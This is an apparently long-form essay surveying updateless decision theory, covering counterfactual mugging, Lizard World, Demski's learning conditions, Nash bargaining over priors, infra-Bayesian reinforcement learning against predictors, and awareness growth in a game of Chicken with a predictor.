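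Another participant defended the distinction by considering an agent with unlimited computing power, which could finish every calculation. The agent would have no mathematical uncertainty left, because each mathematical question has only one consistent answer, but it would still need observations to find out which of many consistent worlds it lives in. Standard probability theory already describes such an agent. Its axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets them out, give every tautology a probability of 1, and some versions extend this to all logical truths.

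That is a good reason to think the two kinds of *fact* differ, but the rule has to sort ways of *learning* facts. The parity of $Q$ is a mathematical fact by this test, but the agent in Nesov's problem learned about it by looking at a calculator's display. An agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the calculator, so the problem arises only for limited agents, and the test doesn't settle whether they should update on the display.

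### Counting the same evidence twice

One argument for setting observations aside doesn't involve Omega. It applies to agents that count what many other agents do toward the value of their own choice, as evidential and functional decision theory both allow. Hebbar relies on it in *Operationalizing FDT* (2026), an attempt to turn functional decision theory into a procedure one can follow.

Suppose $N$ copies of an agent, spread across a very large universe, each use a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time to check the same mathematical claim, which initially has even odds of being true. Each copy whose calculator shows "true" may take a bet that wins 1 dollar if the claim is true and loses 1,000 dollars if it is false. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings and knows that every copy that sees "true" will choose as it does. At 99 per cent confidence, the bet has an expected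 value of $0.99-10=-9.01$ dollars for a single bettor.

But suppose the agent updates on its display and then adds up the results for all the copies that bet. If the claim is true, $0.99N$ copies see "true" and win a dollar each. If it is false, $0.01N$ copies see "true" and lose 1,000 each. The agent calculates

$$0.99\times 0.99N-0.01\times 10N\approx 0.88N$$

and takes the bet. It has used the display twice, once to raise the probability of the claim and again to count how many copies would be betting. With the original odds of one half in place of 0.99 and 0.01, the sum comes to about $-4.5N$, and the agent refuses. Hebbar therefore has the agent never update on observations, but lets it revise its probabilities to some extent in response to logical arguments.

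This problem can arise with proofs as well as observations, so it does not provide a solid basis for distinguishing between observing and calculating. In one example, two independent mathematical statements each have a probability of one half. Half of the copies try to prove one statement and half try to prove the other, and a copy succeeds whenever its statement is true. A copy that succeeds may bet that both statements are true, winning $1 if they are and losing $1.50 otherwise.

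Having proved its own statement, the agent gives the other a probability of one half. If both are true, every copy has a proof and wins. If only its own is true, half of the copies have a proof and lose. It values the bet at

$$0.5\times 1-0.5\times 0.5\times 1.50=0.125$$

dollars per copy, and accepts. Before anyone proved anything, there was one chance in four that both statements were true and one in two that exactly one was, so the same policy was worth $0.25-0.375=-0.125$. Updating on a proof has turned a losing bet into one that looks good.

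The example works only if the agent thinks its choice also determines what copies with the *other* proof will do. If it thinks its choice determines only what copies that proved the same statement will do, it asks for even odds, which is correct. The person who constructed the example considered it weaker than the argument about observations, partly because situations like it are rarer. But another commenter noted that replacing the two proofs with two decisive experiments in cosmology gives the same result. This suggests that the problem comes from which copies the agent thinks its choice affects, regardless of whether it learned by observing or by calculating.

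### Which mathematical facts depend on the agent?

*Operationalizing FDT* suggests another way to decide which facts an agent should set aside, based on whether they depend on its choice. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a published statement of functional decision theory, calls the logical link between two runs of the same procedure subjunctive dependence. To use this concept, an agent needs to know which facts depend on its procedure's output.

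Hebbar represents logical facts as points in a graph and influence between them as arrows. For example, an arrow runs from "my algorithm takes one box" to "Omega puts a million in the box". To evaluate an act, the agent cuts the arrows leading into its own choice, forgets the value of everything downstream of the choice, and then supposes that it chooses that act. In Parfit's hitchhiker, being in town is downstream of whether the algorithm pays. The agent therefore forgets that it has arrived, compares 999 for paying with nothing for refusing, and pays.

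Hebbar is undecided whether to cut the incoming arrows. The choice matters if an agent discovers a proof that it will either die soon or burn 10 dollars, but not both, even though burning money has no influence on its survival. An agent that cuts the arrows keeps its money, and one that only forgets what is downstream burns it. Hebbar also doubts that an agent could find such a proof without a real dependence between burning the money and surviving.

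Drawing the graph is harder. For ordinary causes, one can learn a lot about where the arrows go by checking which variables are conditionally independent. That doesn't work for facts the agent already knows. If $P(A)=1$, then $P(A\wedge B)=P(A)\,P(B)$ for every $B$, so a known fact looks independent of everything. To use this test, the agent would have to make itself artificially ignorant, for instance by erasing arguments from its model of the world or by returning to a logical inductor's beliefs from an earlier day. That brings back the difficulty of finding a suitable earlier state.

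Hebbar's third proposal avoids this by comparing proofs. Let $\ell(A)$ be the length of the shortest proof of $A$. Roughly, two facts depend on each other if proving them together is shorter than proving them separately:

$$\ell(A\wedge B)<\ell(A)+\ell(B).$$

Suppose it takes 1,000 lines to prove that an agent takes one box, and 1,100 lines to prove that a predictor running the agent's code fills the box. The second proof contains most of the first, so a joint proof might need only 1,100 lines instead of 2,100. A proof about a distant digit of pi would share almost nothing with either. An agent can make these comparisons even when it knows all the facts, so it doesn't have to pretend to be ignorant of any. Since people become confident of many statements without proving them, Hebbar would extend the comparisons to informal arguments.

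The measure is a proposal, and Hebbar would want to check that the resulting graphs match intuitions about what influences what. One commenter objected that it captures only positive dependence. In probability theory, one fact can make another less likely, but having a proof of one statement can't make another harder to prove. The measure is symmetric, so by itself it can't show whether the prediction depends on the act or the act on the prediction. Hebbar hopes to infer the direction from patterns of independence among larger sets of facts. For now, he starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and revises it.

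If the method worked, there would be no need to distinguish calculations from observations for facts that depend on the agent's choice. The hitchhiker sees that it is in town, while the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor calculates what the predictor did. Each fact depends on the agent's algorithm, so each agent should forget the fact it learned, and the second agent should then take one box.

Neither a coin toss nor a digit of pi depends on anything the agent does, so the agent doesn't forget either of them in this way. It pays in the coin case only because Hebbar adds a separate rule against updating on observations. It refuses to pay in the case of a digit it has calculated, unless it also adopts some form of updatelessness about logic. Hebbar's rule still requires a boundary between working through an argument internally and consulting an external calculator. Hebbar calls that boundary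 "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether there is a better way.

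## Updating on old facts eventually

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* sorts facts by how long ago the agent learned them. An agent may set aside a fact it has just learned, but it should eventually judge its policies by probabilities that take that fact into account. Such an agent still pays Omega when the coin has just landed, but stops if Omega keeps asking for money over the same coin toss.

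### One coin, asked about every week

Omega tells the agent that its coin landed tails and asks for 100 dollars, and the agent pays. A week later, Omega returns and asks for another 100 dollars based on the same toss. Omega will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent 10,000 dollars in each week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

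Judged from the original prior, a policy of paying for $k$ weeks is worth

$$0.5\times 10{,}000\,k-0.5\times 100\,k=4{,}950\,k,$$

so a fully updateless agent pays for ever. (Demski has the agent discount later money, which keeps the total finite, and assumes that it can afford the payments.) Paying in some weeks and refusing in others is better than never paying and worse than always paying.

Demski expects readers who would happily pay in the first week to have doubts by the hundredth, and stronger doubts if Omega uses a binary digit of pi instead of a coin. Several readers had no such doubts about the coin. One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* was willing to pay for the remaining 50 years of a lifetime. At one visit a week, that means risking 260,000 dollars for an equal chance of 26 million. Another commenter thought the game was the same as a single mugging with a recurring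 payment. A third commenter would always pay on the coin but was inclined never to pay on the digit.

These readers have a point, because once Omega has explained the arrangement, further visits give the agent no information relevant to its choice. Demski later agreed that the example convinces only people who already share the intuition, and thought a second example more persuasive.

### Lizard World

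Decision problems usually come with stated probabilities, and we assume the agent's prior matches them. A more realistic agent has to learn from experience that Omega exists, tells the truth and predicts well. To learn this, it needs a prior that gives some probability to a great many worlds. The standard example is Solomonoff's prior, which does so for every world a computer program could generate.

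In some of those worlds, an agent does better with a strange policy. Demski imagines an agent that might have found itself in Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They richly reward anyone whose policy is updateful, including in what it prescribes on Earth.

Demski gives Lizard World a prior probability of 50 per cent, but far less is enough. Suppose its probability is 0.01 and the lizards pay 1,000,000 dollars to an agent whose policy is to refuse Omega. Judged from the prior, the two policies gain

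$$\text{refuse: } 0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=10{,}000,\qquad \text{pay: } 0.99\times 4{,}950\approx 4{,}900.$$

The agent therefore refuses Omega on Earth. With these payoffs, it refuses whenever the probability of Lizard World is above about 0.5%.

No-mega, the rival predictor who rewarded people for refusing Omega, had the same effect. Lizard World shows the effect on learning more clearly. The agent may have lived on Earth for 40 years without seeing a lizard pay anyone, but it still acts to get the lizards' reward because nothing it sees can lower a prior probability.

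One commenter asked why this is a special problem for updateless agents, since an updateful agent might also believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski answered that an updateful agent can overcome such a belief. Evidence can lower its probability, a prior that favours simple hypotheses may penalize it from the start, and people can give the agent feedback on its estimates of how valuable actions are. Neither evidence nor feedback changes the prior weight of Lizard World, and Demski doubts that a preference for simplicity would rule such worlds out.

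Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward a policy might cancel out worlds that punish it. Suppose a second world, with probability 0.008, gives a million dollars to agents whose policy is to pay Omega. Paying is then worth about 12,861 dollars and refusing 10,000, so the agent pays. Demski admitted overstating the problem but thought the rewards and punishments were unlikely to cancel completely. Even if they mostly cancel, the agent's behavior on Earth depends on a small difference between two probabilities that it has no good way to estimate.

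A third reply was that a limited agent should spend its computing power on worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse. Lizards with similar limits would ignore us for the same reason, and lizards with vastly more power would gain nothing by trying to influence agents too weak to analyse them. This is a good reason not to search for Lizard Worlds, but it is less helpful to an agent that has already thought of one, since the calculation above takes no effort.

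### Two conditions on learning

$P_0$ is the agent's original prior, and $P_n$ gives the probabilities it would have after updating on everything it learned up to time $n$. Demski proposes two conditions that an agent might have to meet to count as learning.

*Learning-UDT* requires that for every $n$ there be a time after which all the agent's decisions maximize expected utility under $P_n$. This includes $P_0$, so the agent's decisions must eventually be optimal under its original prior too. An agent can meet the condition only if the optimal decisions under $P_0$, $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on eventually agree.

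*Eventual Learning* lets the agent replace its prior. At each time $t$, the agent picks the best policy according to $P_{f(t)}$, where $f$ now sets how much of its experience the agent uses and grows without limit. Choosing $f(t)=t$ would make the agent fully updateful, so Demski has a slower-growing $f$ in mind.

Suppose time runs in weeks, $f(t)$ is $t/100$ rounded down, and Omega announces in week 1 that the coin fell tails. Under Eventual Learning, the agent judges by $P_0$ through week 99 and pays 99 times, losing 9,900 dollars. From week 100 it judges by $P_1$, which includes the result of the toss, and never pays again. Learning-UDT gives no usable guidance in this game, because paying is better every week under $P_0$, refusing is better every week under $P_1$, and no course of action satisfies both in the long run. An agent can meet the condition only by having a prior that rules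 out such endless games.

If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the two conditions give the same result. In week 500, the agent under Eventual Learning uses $P_5$, which reflects five weeks' experience of Omega but not the latest toss. Heads therefore still has a probability of one half, and the agent pays. Learning-UDT also recommends paying, because all later tosses are uncertain under each $P_n$. Demski wants an agent that learns how Omega behaves and still pays on each new coin.

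Eventual Learning also handles the Lizard World problem. If the agent discovered in its first week that it lives on Earth, then from week 100 it updates on that fact and gives Lizard World a probability near zero. It therefore starts to pay Omega on new coins, whereas a fully updateless agent would refuse.

Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how badly an updateless agent can fail to learn, and does not claim that rationality demands it. It remains an open problem whether a prior could be broad enough to learn from and still make an ordinary updateless agent satisfy the condition. Such a prior would have to limit how much an act in one branch matters in others. According to Demski and colleagues, the agent's choice in one branch doesn't matter in the others when it has a negligible effect both on the probabilities of the branches and on what the agent expects to get in the others.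 An updateless agent then behaves in that branch as if it had updated. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* similarly separates an act's effects on the future from its effects on the past and on other branches, and considers an agent with a limited budget for acting on the last two kinds.

Demski compares a limit of this sort to the common assumption in learning theory that the world contains no inescapable traps. Nobody believes this is true, but an agent that might fall into such a trap at any step can't safely explore. Limited computing power might also impose a limit by itself, since a bounded agent can believe in only finitely many links between branches at any one time.

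One reader thinks that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn, and would have the agent keep its prior about physics but learn about logic. This is similar to the proposal to update only on calculations. The reader believes that a condition from their own research implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

### Does the prior give a good reason?

In the essay, an imaginary defender of orthodox Bayesian views objects to both conditions. An agent that follows Eventual Learning will want to rewrite itself. In the example above, the agent in week 99 still judges by $P_0$ and foresees that it will refuse from the next week on. By its current standard, refusing forgoes 4,950 dollars a week for ever, so it would accept an offer to make it pay permanently. An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT avoids this because its prior excludes endless games and Lizard Worlds.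 But Demski concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that reality doesn't exclude them, and the defender calls it delusional to adopt such a prior for convenience.

Demski first replied that nobody had proved that updateless agents don't want to rewrite themselves. The tiling theorems of 2025 have since proved this under strong assumptions. The more important reply, about priors that don't meet those assumptions, is that an agent with a very broad prior starts out so ignorant that it will probably rewrite itself by mistake. If we can see that an updateless agent has trouble learning, a rational agent can see it too.

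The defender then says that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its actual situation only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that "prior reason" is not the same as "good reason". The agent that refuses Omega because of the lizards has a reason in its prior, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million dollars, but that reason is good only if the prior was trustworthy. In textbook problems it is, because whoever wrote the problem made the prior match the situation.

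Can an agent distrust its own prior? The defender cites a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, on which an agent that rates possible beliefs by how useful they will be for its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. Demski points out that this holds only for rival beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. In symbols, she trusts him about $X$ if

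$$P_A\big(X\mid P_B(X)=y\big)=y,$$

which means that on learning that Bob gives $X$ a probability of $y$, she does the same.

The defender replies that Alice's prior already determines how she should react to Bob's beliefs, so she can treat them as one more observation and doesn't need to change her prior. Demski answers that Bob's beliefs may be too large for this. To plan for everything Bob might believe, Alice would have to represent every possible state of a mind as big as her own or bigger. The same applies to an agent's own later beliefs, which gives a limited agent a reason to adopt them when they arrive. This argument alone still leaves full updatelessness as the ideal that limited agents fall short of, and Demski wants to dispute that too.

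### The idea of a correct prior

Demski therefore asks the defender to suppose that we know exactly what humans value and can build an updateless AI that pursues it, so we only have to choose its prior. A very broad prior would lead the AI to sacrifice real people's interests for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, while a very well-informed one would make it refuse bargains like Omega's that we might endorse. The defender suggests giving the AI our own prior, but nobody knows exactly what that is.

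Suppose we have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and the AI will be able to work out that ours is $P_1$. If the AI stays updateless about this and always gives the two equal weight, the influence of $P_2$ will lead to a catastrophe by the standards of $P_1$. The defender agrees that the AI should update on which prior is the human one. Demski replies that we are in the same position as the AI, because we are still finding out which prior we ought to use, so we shouldn't be updateless about that question either.

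Demski thinks this uncertainty is about which beliefs we would endorse, so it is slightly wrong to describe it as uncertainty about our own beliefs. It requires a standard for priors besides accuracy, because the most accurate prior would assign probability 1 to tails. Demski suggests calling the coin fair if the toss fits naturally into a sequence in which heads comes up about half the time, with no other pattern that the agent is clever enough to exploit.

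This standard would settle the case of Late, the robot whose first beliefs came from an archive that reported the toss. The coin was fair whatever the archive reported, so Late should have started with even odds and should pay. But the standard gives no reason to stop paying on a coin that Omega uses every week, because that coin was fair when Omega tossed it, however long ago that was. The argument about $P_1$ and $P_2$ supports learning which prior is correct, and it may justify dismissing the lizards, but it doesn't support updating on how a fair coin fell, which Eventual Learning also requires. One commenter took roughly this position. They saw nothing wrong with paying every week and considered the choice of prior a philosophical problem that has little to do with learning.

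Another commenter objected that no update is certain to be safe. Somebody could punish an agent for updating on which beliefs it endorses, just as Omega's game penalizes it for updating on the coin. Demski is willing to assume that nobody will do this in order to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory also works tolerably well when the assumption fails. The assumption is easier to accept than a general ban on muggings, but it doesn't solve the problem Soto raised about policy selection, which is how to know in advance which facts are safe to use.

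It is also unclear why an agent would need to update to learn the right prior. One commenter proposed a case in which one envelope holds 100 dollars, opening the other costs 10,000 dollars, and a long computation reveals which is which. An ordinary updateless agent plans to do the computation and open the envelope it indicates. The commenter asked where Demski's AI would need to do more than this.

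Demski answered with an example that *Geometric UDT* (2025) works through with numbers. An AI thinks it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out which. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth 0. In the harder version, the outcome's worth under each set of values also depends on what the AI would have done in the world where humans value the other thing.

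| Policy | Values count only their own world | Values count both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Whatever humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite of what they value | 0 | 95 |

If each set of values applies only to its own world, the updateless AI does what people turn out to want, as with the envelopes. If the values extend to both worlds, it makes rainbows even after learning that people love puppies. Demski thinks human values may well extend to other worlds, for instance if we care about what happens inside a simulation or a mathematical structure.

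The commenter concluded that the AI is then right to make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make and it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is actual. Demski agreed that this would be so if the even odds described what people want. If the odds instead describe uncertainty about a definite set of values, always making rainbows risks an avoidable disaster by the values people really have. Expected utility under the prior is the same in both cases, so anyone who wants the AI to treat them differently needs another rule for choosing policies.

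### Bargaining over the policy

Scott Garrabrant and another researcher, who writes as Diffractor, had suggested to Demski that an agent might treat its hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The agent splits its prior into hypotheses and looks for a policy that is a fair deal among them. Demski uses the solution of John Nash, which starts from a fallback in case the parties can't agree and maximizes the product of their gains over it. With $\pi_0$ for the fallback policy and $\mathbb{E}_h$ for expectation under hypothesis $h$, the agent chooses

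$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\prod_h\big(\mathbb{E}_h[U\mid\pi]-\mathbb{E}_h[U\mid\pi_0]\big).$$

The resulting policy is still the best one under some prior, but the bargain determines the weights in that prior, so the prior need not give a fair coin even odds.

Counterfactual mugging is an awkward case for this approach. A policy of paying loses the agent 100 dollars in the tails branch and gains it 10,000 in the heads branch, and the agent in the heads branch has no way to compensate the agent in the tails branch. A deal between them is possible only if it covers more than this one game. For example, if Omega also ran a second game on the same toss with the sides reversed, a policy of paying in both games would leave the agent 9,900 dollars ahead in either branch.

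Demski also gives a toy calculation in which the agent sometimes pays. The agent starts with 500 dollars, Omega asks for 100 dollars on five occasions, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
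| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

Two payments give the highest product, so the agent pays twice and then stops. This matches the intuition about the weekly mugging, but the result depends on a fallback in which both branches end up with nothing. If the fallback is to refuse every time and keep the 500 dollars, any payment leaves the tails branch worse off than it would be without an agreement, so the agent never pays.

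*Geometric UDT* uses the policy an updateful agent would follow as its fallback. For the AI in the harder puppy example, that means making whatever people turn out to value. Any policy that is better for one hypothesis is worse for the other, so the AI keeps to the fallback and avoids the disaster.

Under the same rule, whether the agent pays Omega depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses because paying makes the tails hypothesis worse off. If one hypothesis covers a fair coin that might land either way, the agent pays because paying gains that hypothesis 4,950 dollars in expectation. The division therefore determines which facts the agent is updateless about, but the bargaining rule doesn't specify how to divide the prior.

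Lizard World also blocks paying here, however improbable it is, if it counts as a separate hypothesis. The updateful fallback already refuses to pay Omega, so it already earns the lizards' million, and a policy of paying would take that away. Demski had hoped that a fair bargain would give little to hypotheses as greedy as this one.

Demski acknowledges a related defect when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. No policy can benefit both, so the product can't rise above zero even when every other hypothesis would gain. A commenter noticed that two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the formula could select a policy that is worse for both parties. Excluding policies that are worse than the fallback for any party would prevent that, but it wouldn't solve the problem of opposed hypotheses.

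### Learning against a predictor

Machine learning researchers have approached the same difficulty by studying what agents learn when their surroundings respond to their policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents that estimate the value of each act from experience. They proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, which means that every act it prescribes is the best one given that the agent has that policy. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is not ratifiable, because an agent that reliably takes one box will find it full and will get a little more whenever it tries taking both. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but some learners can't settle on one.

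Infra-Bayesianism is a framework meant to do better. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel, discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a way to handle worlds that are too complicated for the agent's hypotheses or that simulate what the agent will do. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and picks the policy whose worst expected result across them is best. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent records what that branch would have contributed to its total, so that its later choices stay consistent with its earlier plan.

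Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version and ran it on Newcomb's problem. The visible box holds 1 dollar, and the closed box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that one. The agent chooses a probability $p$ of taking one box, and a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads this policy. The expected reward is

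$$10\big[(2\alpha-1)\,p+(1-\alpha)\big]+(1-p),$$

which rises with $p$ whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and two boxes below it, and earned the best possible reward.

This doesn't show that an agent can learn to deal with a predictor, because Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the complete table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy. They state that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The agent only had to compare policies in a problem it already understood, which any updateless agent can do. Demski asks how an agent can learn that it faces such a problem and remain willing to pay Omega.

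Their other experiments test untrustworthy priors more directly. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and in risky worlds the lever that usually gives the higher reward sometimes loses 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out 99 per cent sure that its world was safe, its catastrophe rate was 0.65, compared with 0.04 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The median shortfall from the best possible policy was about 610 for the Bayesian and 10 for the infra-Bayesian. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall of about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the right prior.

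Preparing for the worst thus protects an agent from a bad prior but does not identify the correct one, and the agent loses a lot by it if the danger is imaginary. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no sequence of connected decisions. Aryal and colleagues did not test it on counterfactual mugging, with one coin or with many.

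## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

The agent that worried about Lizard World had already thought of it, but a limited agent will also overlook some possibilities and may think of them only after it has settled on a policy. Philosophers call becoming aware of new possibilities awareness growth. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin propose that the agent revise its prior to include the new possibility, then follow the policy it should have chosen at the outset. They had in mind early AI systems, which might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant, because each side in a commitment race gains by committing first.

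### Why conditioning can't add a possibility

Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, imagines someone who is unsure of their friend Jan's politics and assigns a probability of 3/12 to liberal, 2/12 to centrist and 7/12 to conservative. If they learn that Jan is not a conservative, conditioning removes that possibility and scales up the other two to 3/5 and 2/5.

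Now suppose that they learn nothing about Jan, but come across the concept of a leftist for the first time. They need a probability for "Jan is a leftist", and conditioning can't supply one. The three old probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a possibility incompatible with all three. Conditioning on evidence $E$ replaces $P(X)$ with

$$P(X\mid E)=\frac{P(X\wedge E)}{P(E)},$$

so if $P(X)$ is zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, explain that conditioning changes the probabilities over a fixed set of possibilities, whereas awareness growth changes the set. In their example, a filmgoer expects either a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German. If the filmgoer realizes that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, each old possibility splits in two. Steele and Stefánsson call this refinement. If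 the filmgoer realizes that the film could be a drama, the list gets longer, which they call expansion.

An agent can't plan its response to a possibility it hasn't thought of. It may know that it will think of new possibilities, but as Pettigrew points out, it can't ask what it would do on thinking of a particular one without already thinking of it. This is awkward for an updateless agent, which can specify an act for every observation but chooses those acts by considering only the worlds in its prior. Its policy may even be impossible to follow, as when a player discovers halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move they had planned.

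### Playing Chicken with a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive on). Each driver most wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is a crash. In the version that Macé and colleagues use, one driver is a predictor that moves first. It foresees the policy of the other driver, Alice, and makes whichever move is best for itself given that policy. Alice sees the move and then makes her own.

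Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, minus 1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and minus 10 if they crash. Daring is her better reply when the predictor swerves, so she only has to decide what to do when it dares. An updateful Alice who sees the predictor dare will swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. The predictor foresees this and dares. An updateless Alice compares whole policies and realizes the predictor will swerve if her policy is to dare regardless, so she adopts that policy and gets 0.

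Some predictors, however, may dare whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call this the "crazy" type, though such a predictor need not be irrational. It might want to crash, or it might be holding out for terms it considers fair. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her. If she swerves when the predictor dares, both types dare. The two policies are therefore worth

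$$U(\text{always dare})=-10p,\qquad U(\text{swerve when dared})=-1,$$

and she should swerve if $p$ is above 1/10. With $p=0.05$, always daring is worth minus 0.5, so she should dare. With $p=0.5$ it is worth minus 5, so she should swerve.

The advice to always dare when $p=0.05$ is harder to follow than it looks. A normal predictor never dares against an Alice who always dares, so if she sees the predictor dare, she can work out that it is crazy and that she is about to crash, but under her policy she still drives on. She is like the agent who pays Omega after seeing tails. Her policy was better because of what it gained her in the other 95 per cent of cases.

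### Thinking of the crazy predictor too late

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring, certain that the predictor will swerve, and it dares. Only then does it occur to her that some predictors might dare no matter what. (She might also wonder whether her eyes had deceived her, but the example leaves that out.) *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes three ways in which she could respond:

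- A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and carries on with its old policy.
- An *ex ante optimal open-minded* agent replaces its prior with the one it should have had at the outset, judged by everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the best policy under that prior, choosing among those that fit what it has already done.
- An *unexploitable open-minded* agent does the same, unless revising its policy would let an adversary profit from having made it think of the new possibility. In that case it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before.

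The second rule resembles Meacham's proposal that an agent do what it would have bound itself to do at the start, except that the starting point changes as the agent thinks of more possibilities. The table gives each agent's response to the dare and the value of its policy under the rebuilt prior.

| Agent | Rebuilt prior gives $p=0.05$ | Rebuilt prior gives $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | dares, −0.5 | dares, −5 |
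| Ex ante optimal | dares, −0.5 | swerves, −1 |
| Unexploitable | dares, −0.5 | dares, −5 |

The closed-minded and unexploitable agents act alike here but would differ in a game without an adversary. If both discovered a new rule halfway through a game of patience, only the unexploitable agent would change its plan.

The dare made Alice think of crazy predictors, but she doesn't update on it when she rebuilds her prior. She sets $p$ to the probability she should have given them before the game began. Demski's conditions on learning go further, since under them she would eventually judge by old observations too.

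### Daring to make her think

Suppose Alice is the ex ante optimal kind of agent and would give crazy predictors a probability of one half as soon as she thought of them. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, but if it swerves, the thought will never occur to her and she will dare. The predictor therefore dares, and she gets minus 1. A closed-minded Alice would have got 0 against the same predictor.

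Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if, for some priors, an adversary can do best by making it aware of something that leads it to prefer a policy worth less against that adversary than the one it preferred before. In this game, no policy is both unexploitable and ex ante optimal when $p$ is above 1/10. Always daring is the only unexploitable policy that was also acceptable to Alice at the outset, but under the rebuilt prior it is worth less than swerving. The same conflict can arise wherever an adversary can make the agent aware of a fact and the resulting change of policy does worse against that adversary but better on average over all the cases the agent might be in.

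The authors prefer the ex ante optimal agent. If Alice endorses her rebuilt prior and rejects any policy that is worse under it, she has to accept that some predictors will exploit her. In replies to readers, the authors add that she ends up no worse off than if she had known everything from the start. An Alice who had always given crazy predictors a probability of one half would swerve when dared, so normal predictors would dare her. A closed-minded Alice does better against normal predictors only because she acts as though she had never heard of crazy ones.

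The unexploitable rule also does not depend on how likely exploitation is. Suppose that, under the rebuilt prior, 99 per cent of predictors are crazy. The rule still requires Alice to dare, at an expected loss of 9.90, to avoid losing 1 to the remaining 1 per cent. It is hard to see why being exploited should matter so much more than crashing.

The case for the unexploitable agent is stronger if Alice can't trust the prior she rebuilds. One reader objected that in ordinary Chicken, a commitment is worth less if the driver can revoke it. The authors replied that Alice may lose to exploiters but is still maximizing the right expectation. But she bases that expectation on a prior she put together in a hurry, about an idea an opponent chose to give her. Suppose one predictor in a hundred is crazy, but Alice guesses one half because she has no better estimate. She then swerves and loses 1 a game,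 when always daring would lose her only 0.10 on average. The unexploitable agent would avoid this mistake by always daring, but if half of all predictors really were crazy, it would lose 5 a game on average while Alice lost 1.

A closed-minded updateless agent never departs from its plan, but an open-minded one might. Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to close its mind only under at least one of three conditions, which is less often than the self-modification argument might suggest: being open-minded takes more computation, it may lead to beliefs or preferences the agent doesn't now endorse, or others treat an open-minded agent differently. The predictor does treat Alice differently, but she doesn't know that when she chooses her policy. She is certain that the predictor will swerve, so she sees no reason to bind herself to dare. An agent that knows only that it will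 think of something new can't calculate whether ignoring it would be better.

### Keeping the old ratios

What an open-minded Alice does depends on $p$, so she needs a way to set it. The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It tells the agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities. In the form that Steele and Stefánsson discuss, if $P$ is the agent's probability function before its awareness grows and $P^+$ the one after, then

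$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}$$

for any two incompatible basic propositions $A$ and $B$ that had positive probability. (A basic proposition contains no "and", "or" or "not".) When conditioning eliminates a possibility, it scales up the rest and keeps their ratios. Reverse Bayesianism scales them down in the same way to make room for a new one. If Jan's friend decides to give "leftist" a probability of 1/4, the probabilities of liberal, centrist and conservative fall to 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16, still in the ratio 3 to 2 to 7.

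This would be enough for some updateless agents. Suppose an agent facing Omega realizes that the coin could have landed on its edge, in which case Omega would not have asked for money or paid any. If the new possibility has probability $x$ and the ratio of heads to tails stays at one to one, a policy of paying is worth $4{,}950(1-x)$, so the agent should pay unless it is certain that the coin would land on its edge.

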